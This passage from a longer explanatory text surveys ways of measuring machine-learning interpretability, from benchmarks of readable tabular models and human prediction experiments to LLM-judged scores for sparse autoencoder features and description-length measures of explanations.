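Billa et al. compared interpretable methods only with each other, so their results cannot show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of interpretable additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

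TabArena, a larger and more recent comparison, is less favourable to readable models. It is a public benchmark of 51 tabular data sets, and *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its ranking of 99 entries. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), an entry rated 400 points above another is expected to win 91% of comparisons between them, and a random forest with default settings is rated 1,000. A method's improvability is the percentage by which the best method on each data set has a lower error, averaged over all data sets.

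| Method | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | pretrained neural network | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | sum of many trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | vote of many trees | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

All the ratings except the first are for tuned models that average several versions. The EBM is ahead of the random forest, which Breiman graded A+ for prediction. It loses to LightGBM in about seven comparisons out of ten, but usually by a small margin, since the improvability figures imply that LightGBM's errors are very roughly 4% lower. Kumo-Tabular's errors are roughly 17% lower than the EBM's, and its rating implies that it beats the EBM almost every time.

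That last gap is new. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, the leading method had a rating of 1,569 and the EBM 1,292, with an improvability of 14.4%. The methods that have since moved ahead are mostly large networks pretrained on other tables, often artificial ones. They take a new data set as input and predict without further training. Rudin wrote in July 2025 that neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems and could not make any. The benchmark does not separate noisy data sets from clean ones, so it doesn't directly refute her. But on average across these data sets, a readable model now falls further behind the leading method in accuracy than it did in 2025.

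On a single noisy problem the cost can still be close to zero. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. They scored ten models by the chance that a randomly chosen person with a heart attack gets a higher risk score than one without. The EBM reached 0.843, the best black box 0.844 and plain logistic regression 0.841. The choice of inputs mattered far more. Removing two inputs that tend to follow a diagnosis, such as a chest scan, lowered every model's score by about 0.05. The best black box, a pretrained network, also needed 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, a job that took the EBM a tenth of a second. (The pretrained networks in the study were older than those now at the top of TabArena.)

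### Whether the readable models are in fact easier to read

Researchers have tested the second premise much less than the first. Billa et al. chose not to measure interpretability across different kinds of model because they knew of no objective way to do it, and Kruschel and colleagues assessed it by examining the models' plots themselves. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study in policy settings that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable. If this holds more widely, the usual argument is wrong about which models people find easier to understand, as well as about accuracy. People who recommend additive models on the assumption that anyone can follow them would also be wrong.

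The heart attack study suggests a more limited advantage. Its EBM had 37 inputs and further terms for pairs of them, too many for most people to work through in their heads, but an analyst can inspect each term separately. At a single risk threshold, the model detected 89.0% of past heart attacks among men but only 75.4% among women. Bin Tareaf and colleagues could see that sex affected the predictions partly through its interactions with age, general health and smoking. They removed the terms that involved sex and adjusted the baseline for each group, which cut the average gap from about 13 percentage points to 1. Using separate thresholds for men and women worked about equally well, however, and also closed the gap for a black box, so the EBM's added benefit was that it showed where the disparity came from.

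### Why the results do not extend to language and images

All of these comparisons included a readable model, but no readable model competes with those that write essays or describe photographs. The columns of a table are already human concepts, such as income or age, so a reader can understand a curve showing how each one affects the prediction. The inputs of an image model are the brightness values of single pixels. An additive model would have a curve for each pixel, but one pixel's brightness is almost no evidence of whether the picture contains a chair, and moving the chair slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels. A single word is more informative than a single pixel, but its effect also depends heavily on the other words.

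Breiman's own results contain an early sign of this. The largest difference between tree and forest, in percentage points, was on handwritten digits, where the inputs were 256 pixels. The single tree got 17.1% wrong, the forest 6.2% and a neural network designed for the task 5.1%. In an earlier project, he had used a decision tree to detect chlorine in chemical compounds with about 95% accuracy from their mass spectra, which are also long lists of raw measurements. But that tree chose from 1,500 yes/no questions based on what was known about how chlorine shows up in a spectrum, so people had supplied the concepts in advance and the tree did not have to work from the raw measurements. Nobody has a comparable list of questions that would let a small tree translate a paragraph or write a program.

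Rudin agrees that her argument does not cover these tasks. She describes vision and language as problems without noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and accepts that very complex networks dominate them. This description fits image recognition better than language models, because many different words can plausibly follow the same text. For language, the second Rashomon condition is a more serious problem, because no known class of hand-readable models comes close to approximating a large language model. The statistical analysis leads to the same conclusion. With enormous training sets, estimation error matters less, so the comparison depends mostly on approximation error, which would be far larger for a readable class.

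The Rashomon argument could still apply among neural networks. Breiman trained a small network a hundred times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. If large networks also have many equally accurate versions, some may be easier to interpret than the one ordinary training produces. Researchers have begun to look for more interpretable versions by training language models with most of their weights set to zero, and have measured how much this reduces performance.

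## Scoring interpretability by how well people and machines predict the model

One way to measure interpretability is to give a reader an explanation of a model and then ask what the model will do with new inputs. The score is the share of correct answers:

score = (1/n) Σ 1[reader's prediction for input i = model's output for input i]

The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. A prediction is correct if it matches what the model does, even when the model is wrong. If the lender's model refuses someone who would have repaid, a reader who predicts the refusal is correct.

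The score needs a baseline. If the lender's model approves 90% of applicants, anyone can score 90% by always answering "approve". A loan officer who has watched the model for a year may do better without knowing how it works. The value of an explanation is therefore how much it improves a reader's accuracy.

Even then, how well people predict a model may not show how well they understand it. An engineer who fully understands a hash function still can't predict its output by hand, and a false explanation can improve predictions. For example, the refusal letter that blames short employment would help readers guess the loan model's decisions if people who are new to their jobs also tend to miss payments.

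### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed three levels at which to test an explanation:

- **Application-grounded:** real users do a real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with the help of the explanation, while researchers check whether they make fewer errors.
- **Human-grounded:** people, often without special training, do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change in the input to get a different output.
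- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part. A formal property, such as the sparsity of a model, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

Tests without people are cheap, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate after experiments have shown that the property they measure helps people. Tests on real tasks are the most convincing and the most expensive. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reported that researchers who study language models rarely run them.

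### Running a model by hand

Several human-grounded experiments from 2018 and 2019 tested common assumptions about what makes a model readable. They used models small enough for people to calculate by hand, so their results provide little direct evidence about large networks.

One assumption is that more calculation makes a model harder to follow. The loan network takes 24 operations, counting each multiplication, addition, subtraction and comparison as one, while the rule list takes at most three. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such a count predicts how well people can follow a model. The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best.

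Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on artificial data with two to five inputs. For the regression and the network, people followed a worksheet that set out the arithmetic step by step. They first worked out the model's yes-or-no output for one case, then predicted the output if one of the values changed slightly, without blanks for redoing the arithmetic.

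| Model | Correct on the original case | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the last. The network's 54% was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. People could run the network with some success, but they learned almost nothing from doing so about how it would react to a small change.

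The evidence for counting operations as a measure of interpretability is weaker. People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. But their accuracy clearly fell with more operations only for decision trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations, but the only models of that size in the study were networks, so the difficulty could come from the kind of model rather than the amount of arithmetic.

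### Longer rules and new concepts

Counting operations gives every step equal weight, but readers may find some steps much harder than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote lists of rules about which food and medicine suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether a change in the alien's situation would affect whether a recommendation was right. Each of the six experiments had 150 participants, but the analysis covered only 367 of the 900, mainly because the rest had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already do the task.

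Each extra line in a list added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each newly defined concept, such as a name for "rainy and grumpy, or calm" that the rules then use, added about six seconds, and this was significant in both settings. Repeating the same condition in several rules made no significant difference.

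People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when the list named and defined its concepts at the top than when it spelled them out within the rules. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. None of these variations significantly affected accuracy, probably because participants were told to put accuracy before speed.

The time it takes to learn new concepts matters for neural networks because explanations of their internal workings consist largely of new concepts, such as features and circuits. However, every question in the experiments concerned a different alien, so participants had little chance to reuse what they had learned. An engineer who meets the same feature in hundreds of explanations may well make up the time spent learning it.

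### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

It seems natural that someone who can predict a model would also be better at noticing its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some had a model with two inputs and others one with eight. Some saw the formula and others saw only the predictions. The models gave almost identical predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented them. The shorter formula was

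price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

After practicing on ten apartments, people in the first experiment guessed what the model would predict for a new one, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. Those who saw the eight-input formula did worse than people who saw no formula, even though their formula gave them complete information about the model.

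Predicting the model better did not lead people to use it better either. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input formula followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model. Both groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied their model's predictions.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, far too high, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see a formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, participants estimated the price themselves before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth, but warning participants that the apartment had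 an unusual combination of rooms removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the figures on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself.

These results show that a prediction score is a useful measure of interpretability for some purposes but not others. It ranks the two-input formula as the most interpretable, which would be appropriate for field workers who have to apply a rule themselves. But the score would be a poor guide for an employer choosing a model for people whose job is to catch errors. In a task other than prediction, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also found that the number of inputs in an explanation had no detectable effect on people's ability to tell which model was more accurate.

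### Replacing the reader with a language model

Nobody can run a large language model by hand, and a sparse autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had one language model label the neurons of another, and others soon applied the method to the features of sparse autoencoders. It usually works as follows:

1. Researchers run the model on a large collection of text and record where a feature is active.
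2. They show a language model some of the passages that activate the feature and ask it for a short label, such as "text inside quotation marks".
3. They collect new passages, some in which the feature is active and others chosen at random.
4. A language model acting as judge reads the label and predicts which of the new passages activate the feature.
5. The researchers compare these predictions with the feature's recorded activity.

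SAEBench, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of this procedure. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the automated interpretability score as the accuracy of the judge's predictions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write it as

score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

where M is the number of test passages, yₘ is 1 if the feature is active in passage m and 0 otherwise, and ŷₘ is the judge's prediction. A label that lets the judge classify nine out of ten passages correctly scores 0.9. The formula is the same as the one for human readers, with a feature in place of the model and a judge in place of the person.

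Other versions differ in what the judge predicts. In OpenAI's original method, a language model estimated how active the neuron would be, and the score depended on how well its estimates correlated with the real values. This takes a lot of compute. In a test called fuzzing, which takes less, researchers mark certain tokens in a passage, and the judge predicts whether these are the ones that activate the feature.

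All these versions test knowledge of one part of a model, while the people in the earlier experiments had to predict the whole model's output. Even with perfect labels for the loan network's four neurons, a reader could not predict its decisions without also knowing that neuron B counts against refusal and the others count towards it. Likewise, a high average score for a language model's features does not show how the features combine to produce the next word.

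The score also depends on how interpretable a feature is to the judge, which may recognise a programming language or a legal phrase that most people would not. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, the score is a stand-in that researchers should check against human readers before relying on it. Fuzzing scores correlate with scores from the original method, but that only compares one automated test with another.

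### Labels that are too broad

Suppose a feature is active only in passages about ending a rental contract, and its label is "legal text". The random test passages are mostly recipes, news and computer code, so the judge classifies everything correctly and the label gets a perfect score. Someone relying on the label would wrongly expect the feature to be active in a report of a murder trial.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a formula that penalises the vaguest labels. The judge sees four passages in which the feature is active and four in which it is not. If r⁺ is the share of active passages that fit the label and r⁻ is the share of inactive passages that the judge correctly rejects, the feature's score is

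I = 2r⁺r⁻ / (r⁺ + r⁻)

or zero if both shares are zero. A label such as "text", which fits all eight passages, has r⁺ = 1 and r⁻ = 0 and so scores zero, whereas plain accuracy would give it 50%. But "legal text" would still get full marks unless one of the four inactive passages happened to be legal.

A better remedy is to choose harder test passages. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal to use passages that don't activate the feature but are close in meaning to those that do, which in this example would be other legal texts. It also raises the separate problem that one label may describe many features. If thirty features are all labeled "legal text", each can score well on its own, but an engineer could not use the labels to find the one about rental contracts.

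A label can also fail to show gaps in a feature. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words starting with S might be active on 95% of such words but inactive on an arbitrary 5%, because other features activate on those words instead. They call this absorption. The label "words starting with S" would still score well, since a small set of test passages would probably contain few of the exceptions. When the researchers increased the size of their autoencoders from about 4,000 features to 65,000, the automated scores generally rose, but absorption got worse in every design they tested (only slightly in one).

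According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), most of the variance in scores comes from choices in the scoring pipeline. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports structural shortcuts in the data used to evaluate this kind of scoring. Scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same judge, instructions and method of choosing passages.

### Transformers with random weights

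A more basic check is to score a network that has learned nothing. If its features score as well as those of a trained network, a high score cannot show that researchers have found what training produced. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, carried out this check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of each model:

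- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn so that each weight matrix kept its mean and variance
- the same, but with the original lists of numbers that stand for each token
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers every time a token appeared, so that no token looked the same twice

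For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write the labels and act as judge. They used fuzzing and measured the chance that the judge rated a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing would score 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while those of the control were close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier finding by Anthropic's researchers that automated scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

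Heap and colleagues leave the cause open, but the control strongly suggests that the scores depend on each token having a consistent pattern of numbers. A random transformer still produces such patterns, so an autoencoder can devote a feature to a single word, and a label like "the word *serendipitous*" is easy to write and check. The scores collapse when the control removes this consistency.

To see whether the features differed in kind, they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

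H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t, across the passages that activate it most. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds to one token has an H of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an H of 3. In trained models, H rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, H was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The standard score did not capture this difference between the trained and random models.

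The paper first appeared as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but its revised conclusions concern the metrics. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not enough evidence that autoencoders have captured what a transformer has learned, though they now state that they do not claim autoencoders fail to do so. They recommend that researchers routinely report scores for a random network as well.

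The score is correct by the definition at the start of this section, because a feature that responds to one word is easy to predict. But the average score doesn't measure how well people understand the model. A random transformer writes gibberish, so even accurate labels for its features don't explain anything people wanted to know.

### Whether higher scores mean more useful features

Features with clear labels might still be valuable if engineers could use them to control a model. In steering, for example, engineers add a feature's direction to the model's internal activity to push its output towards a topic such as cake. But *Descriptive Collision* notes that an explanation that predicts when a feature is active may fail to predict what happens when someone changes it.

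Wang and colleagues tested the connection with 90 sparse autoencoders, trained on three language models with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They took the interpretability score from SAEBench. To score steering, they had a language model give the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

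They compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across all 4,005 pairs of autoencoders, τ was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

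| Autoencoders compared | τ |
|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 |
| About 50 features active at a time | 0.54 |
| About 160 features active at a time | 0.18 |
| About 520 features active at a time | −0.22 |

The relationship was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders. The negative value at 520 active features comes from only 15 autoencoders and could easily be due to chance.

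Many features have little effect on a model's output, so Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.13 to 0.33, still low on a scale that goes up to 2. The interpretability score no longer predicted which autoencoders benefited (τ = −0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero).

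Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and usefulness are even less closely related among the most effective features. Their calculation does not quite support this, because it compares interpretability with the percentage improvement from selection, not with the steering score after selection. An autoencoder that steers well from the start has less room for a large percentage gain, so τ could be near zero even if the more interpretable autoencoders still steered better after selection. The first result, a weak positive relationship between interpretability and usefulness, is safer.

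SAEBench gives similar reasons for caution. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders and found that improvements on the usual training measures did not reliably carry over to practical tasks. The Matryoshka design scored slightly worse on those measures but kept separate concepts in separate features much better. The researchers also advise against combining their tests into a single score, because the weights would be arbitrary and different users need different things.

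### When the score becomes a training target

Once researchers have a score, they can train systems to raise it. Heap and colleagues recount that in 2024 Choi and colleagues generated several labels for each neuron and trained a smaller language model on the highest-scoring ones, which gave them a cheap labeller. This does not change the network under study, but the labeller can inherit the test's weaknesses. If "legal text" scores as well as "ending a rental contract", the training does not favour the more precise label.

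The risk is greater when researchers optimise the features themselves. Absorption shows how this can go wrong when the target is sparsity instead. Training rewards a sparse autoencoder for keeping few features active, on the assumption that sparse descriptions are easier to read. Every pig is a mammal, so an accurate description of a pig would activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. The autoencoder can activate just one by learning "pig" and "mammal except pigs", which makes the description sparser but the second feature harder to understand. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct the model's activity perfectly with one active feature at a time and still give no insight into the model.

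Training an autoencoder to get high automated scores would probably lead to a different shortcut, favoring features that respond to single words. Such features are easy to label and predict, and even random transformers have plenty of them. They could displace abstract features, which are harder to label but may matter more to what the model does.

Training a whole model to be predictable can fail in an even simpler way, since any reader could perfectly predict a loan model that refuses everyone. Researchers would therefore have to measure the model's accuracy as well. They would also have to test it on kinds of input not used in training, because a model can be predictable in familiar cases and behave differently elsewhere. For labels, the equivalent precautions are to use a judge that was not used in training, include inactive passages close in meaning to the active ones, and check regularly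 with human readers.

None of the formulas above accounts for the length of an explanation. A label for the S feature that listed every exception would predict the feature's activity better than "words starting with S", and a judge could use the list easily even if it ran to several pages. A person would probably prefer the short label and accept a few errors.

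## Scoring interpretability by the length of the explanation

A one-line explanation that is right in 95% of cases can be more useful than a ten-page explanation that is right in all of them. A score based on length therefore also has to measure how far the explanation departs from the model. It has to specify the language of the explanation too, because the same content can take a line in one language and a page in another.

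### Counting steps

*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) scores a model by the smallest number of steps needed to build it from nothing. A step changes one coefficient in a linear model or splits one leaf of a decision tree in two, so the score equals the number of inputs a linear model uses or the number of splits in a tree. The price of interpretability is the accuracy lost by limiting the number of steps. To measure it, an analyst finds the most accurate model within each limit and plots the errors as a curve.

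Two models with the same number of steps can still differ in how easily a reader gets through them. In one of their examples, a formula estimates a child's age from height and weight, both rescaled to a common unit:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

The formula's mean squared error is 0.25, compared with 2.04 for a formula with no inputs. A reader can learn the formula in two steps, starting with either the height term or the weight term. After the first step, the partial formula has an error of 1.13 if the reader started with height and 4.74 if the reader started with weight. The weight term alone does worse than the formula with no inputs because it implies that heavier children are younger.

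The analyst also decides what counts as a step, and this choice can change the score. The lender's policy takes two splits if a split can compare repayments with a share of income, but about 100,000 if a split can only compare one input with a fixed number.

### Error as a function of length

Bits are a common unit for trees, formulas and networks. Rao measures the length of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, and defines two functions for a model f:

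ε(k) = smallest error of any explanation g with K(g) ≤ k

κ(δ) = smallest k that allows an explanation with an error of at most δ

The smallest error possible with an explanation of length k, ε(k), and the shortest length that keeps the error within δ, κ(δ), describe the same curve, since ε(k) ≤ δ exactly when k ≥ κ(δ). Suppose a list of rules refuses 20% of loan applicants because their repayments exceed 40% of their income, and another 5% only because they have missed too many payments. "Approve everyone" is wrong about 25% of applicants. "Refuse if repayments exceed 40% of income" is longer but wrong about only 5%, and the full list of rules is longer still but never wrong.

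These figures are average errors over actual applicants. Rao also considers the worst-case error, the largest error on any possible input. For yes/no decisions, a single mistake puts the worst-case error at its maximum, so it does not fall until the explanation is perfect.

### The complexity gap theorem

Rao's main theorem is that any explanation whose complexity is below K(f) by more than a constant must disagree with f on at least one input. This comes close to restating the definition of K(f). The proof is that if an explanation g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not exceed K(g).

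The theorem still allows an explanation to be much shorter than the network, because K(f) does not depend on the network's size. For example, the rule list explains every decision of the five-million-parameter version of the loan network. Nobody can use the theorem to show that a given explanation of a large network is too short to be exact, because nobody can prove that K(f) is larger than a few thousand bits.

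Rao also claims that average error must be above zero for any explanation with fewer than K(f) bits. This is false if some inputs never occur. Suppose the loan network also contained a random table of a million decisions about applicants with negative incomes. K(f) would be about a million bits, but the rule list, at perhaps a few hundred bits, would still be right about every real applicant.

Rao's proof does consider this case. It constructs a simpler function that matches f on all inputs that occur, then argues that this function plus some corrections would describe f in fewer than K(f) bits. But the corrections take up bits too, so there is no contradiction, and the simpler function is itself a counterexample. (The table would still matter if somebody entered a negative income on purpose, so an average error of zero is not always good enough.)

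In a related theorem, Rao proves that an explanation of a random yes/no function must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs if it is no longer than about 18% of the function's full table. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but writing down three quarters of the table and guessing the rest gives an error of about one eighth. The proof still supports the general point that a description of random behaviour cannot be shortened drastically without many errors.

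Rao concludes from these results that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. The theorems support this only if "negligible" means no wrong answers on any possible input. A regulator might still be able to demand explanations that are right in 99% of real cases, depending on the model. The limits also do not cover explanations of a single decision, such as why one customer's application failed in the Austrian credit case.

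### The number of inputs

Explanations may also have to grow with the number of inputs. Rao considers smooth functions of d inputs between 0 and 1, where the output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. One can describe such a function approximately by dividing the space into small cubes and recording the output at the centre of each. For an error of at most δ, this takes on the order of

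(L/δ)^d × log(L/δ)

bits. If L is 1 and δ is 0.1, the method needs 5 cubes for one input, 64 for two and about a trillion for ten.

This is the length of the description that one method produces, and a much shorter one may exist. The average of ten inputs, for example, is a smooth function of this kind and can be described in one line. Rao offers a second theorem as proof that the exponential growth is unavoidable, but its bound is roughly d × log(L/δ) bits, which grows only in proportion to d. Even that bound cannot hold for every smooth function, since a constant function needs very few bits.

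A counting argument shows that, for the hardest functions, the length of the explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose the input space is divided into cubes, and the function has a small bump in each cube that points up or down at random. An explanation precise enough to show every bump's direction will almost always need about as many bits as there are cubes. So some smooth functions have no short explanation, but trained networks don't necessarily compute functions like these.

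Real data may also make the task easier. Rao shows that if the inputs that occur lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the full input space, the exponent is the dimension of the surface. For data with 1,000 input variables that vary in only about ten independent ways, the exponent falls from 1,000 to about 10. However, even ten dimensions required a trillion cubes in the example above.

### Local explanations

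An explanation that only has to hold near one input never needs to be longer than a global one, because the global one also holds there. Rao claims that the local explanation can be much shorter, needing only about log(Lr/δ) bits to hold within a distance r of the input, however many inputs there are.

This is right for very small neighbourhoods, where the output barely changes and a single number describes it. For larger ones, the proof divides the neighbourhood into about (Lr/δ)^d pieces but omits the space needed to record a value for each. With ten inputs, L = 1, δ = 0.1 and r = 0.5, that is about ten million values. Local explanations are short mainly because they cover little, and a set of them covering every region would be as long as the global explanation.

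### Description length for sparse autoencoders

Since nobody can compute K, practical measures fix a particular code and count bits in that. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this to sparse autoencoders. Imagine sending a friend a record of a network's internal activity on some text. For each token, you send the numbers of the active features and how strongly each is active. You also send the dictionary once, meaning the list of activations that each feature stands for, so that your friend can rebuild the original activity approximately. The cost per token is at most about

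L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where L₀ is the number of active features, D the number of features in the dictionary and B the number of bits for each strength.

Suppose an autoencoder has 32 active features out of 16,384 and uses 8 bits for the strength of each. Identifying a feature takes 14 bits, so the formula gives 32 × (14 + 8) = 704 bits. The order of the features carries no information, and a code that leaves it out needs only about 586 bits. Sending the network's 768 raw numbers at 8 bits each would take 6,144 bits. But the dictionary contains 16,384 × 768 numbers, which take up about 12.6 megabytes at the same precision.

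At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every token in the text, each containing exactly the activity at that token. The table compares the three descriptions for a text of a million tokens.

| Description | Active features | Bits per token | Dictionary | Bits per token including dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | none | 6,144 | none | 6,144 |
| 16,384 features | 32 | 586 | 12.6 MB | 687 |
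| One entry per token | 1 | 20 | 768 MB | 6,164 |

The lookup dictionary is ideal if judged only by sparsity, because just one feature is active at a time. But its full description is slightly longer than the raw data, because it contains the raw data, and it is useless for any token outside the text.

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of their formula because its length is fixed, while the total length of the token descriptions keeps growing. For the autoencoder above, the space saved exceeds the size of the dictionary after about 18,000 tokens. This argument is good for data transmission but weaker for readers, who have to learn the dictionary before they can use it. The dictionary takes up as much space as some twenty novels in plain text, and all of it is numbers. Replacing each entry with a ten-word label would still leave about 160,000 words.

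For a published autoencoder of the language model GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000, Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw activity values. This comparison favors the autoencoder, which reproduces only 93% of the variation in the activity. For a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, they calculate 13,993 bits per token, but their own formula gives about 2,006. The real objection to such a dictionary is its size, since the number of entries would have 602 digits.

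The researchers trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared the description lengths of those with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest autoencoders had features that looked like whole digits memorised from the data, and the least sparse had features that looked like small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description was in between, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Choosing by sparsity alone would have selected the whole digits instead. The researchers judged by eye that the strokes were more meaningful, and handwritten digits are a simple case.

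Minimizing description length can also keep an autoencoder from splitting features needlessly. Suppose properties A and B each occur at 10% of tokens, independently of each other. An autoencoder could have one feature for each, or three features for "A only", "B only" and "both". Using three features lowers the average number active from 0.20 to 0.19, so optimizing for sparsity favors the split. But the number of bits needed to record which features are active rises from 0.938 to 0.954 per token. If A and B occurred together at 8% of tokens, the split would instead lower that number from 0.938 to 0.685, and a separate feature for the combination would be worth having.

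The result depends on the code, though. In the earlier example, an autoencoder learned "pig" and "mammal except pigs". If 10% of passages are about mammals and 2% are about pigs, a code that treats every feature separately needs 0.544 bits for this pair and 0.610 bits for "pig" and "mammal". Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging features in trees, so that "pig" needs no bits unless "mammal" is active. "Pig" and "mammal" then need 0.541 bits, slightly fewer than the other pair.

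A short description can also be unreadable, like a zip file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a reader be able to understand each feature separately and combine the meanings. Otherwise, readers might have to consider features in combination, and 16,384 features form 134 million pairs. The length in bits does not show whether an autoencoder meets this requirement.

### Description length for weights

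An autoencoder describes a network's activity but not the weights that produce it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, instead split the weights into components that add up to the original network. The aim is for each component to carry out one mechanism, such as recalling that the sky is blue, and for any one input to need only a few of them. For an input x, their mechanistic description length is

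Σ (α × rank of component + log₂ C)

The sum runs over the components in use on x, and C is the total number of components. A component's rank is the number of rank-one matrices, the simplest pieces, that make it up. Describing each piece takes α bits, and identifying the component takes log₂ C bits.

The formula determines when two pieces should count as one mechanism. Merging them saves an identifying number whenever both are in use, but wastes α bits whenever only one is. It follows that merging pays if, among the inputs that use either piece, the share that use both exceeds

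α / (α + log₂ C)

With 1,024 components, the threshold is 44% if α is 8 and 62% if α is 16. At α = 0 everything merges back into the original network, and as α grows without limit every component breaks up into single pieces. Braun and colleagues treat α as a setting that controls the resolution of the decomposition, so the number of mechanisms they find depends partly on the value they choose.

Braun and colleagues also give an example of a decomposition that is short, exact and misleading. One could train a separate small expert for each of the network's tasks, without looking at how the network does them, then make each expert a component and define one last component as the original weights minus the sum of the experts. The components add up exactly to the network, and one expert is enough for any input, but none of the components need resemble anything the network does. To exclude such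 cases, they require that removing the unused components, partly or wholly and in any combination, leaves the output nearly unchanged. There are too many combinations to check, so their method estimates each component's influence from gradients.

The method recovered the known mechanisms, with a small error, in three toy networks, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons. On another network with hand-written weights, small changes to the settings led to very different results, and the reported decomposition is the best of many attempts. The method had not yet been scaled beyond toy networks.

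### The cost of interpreting each part

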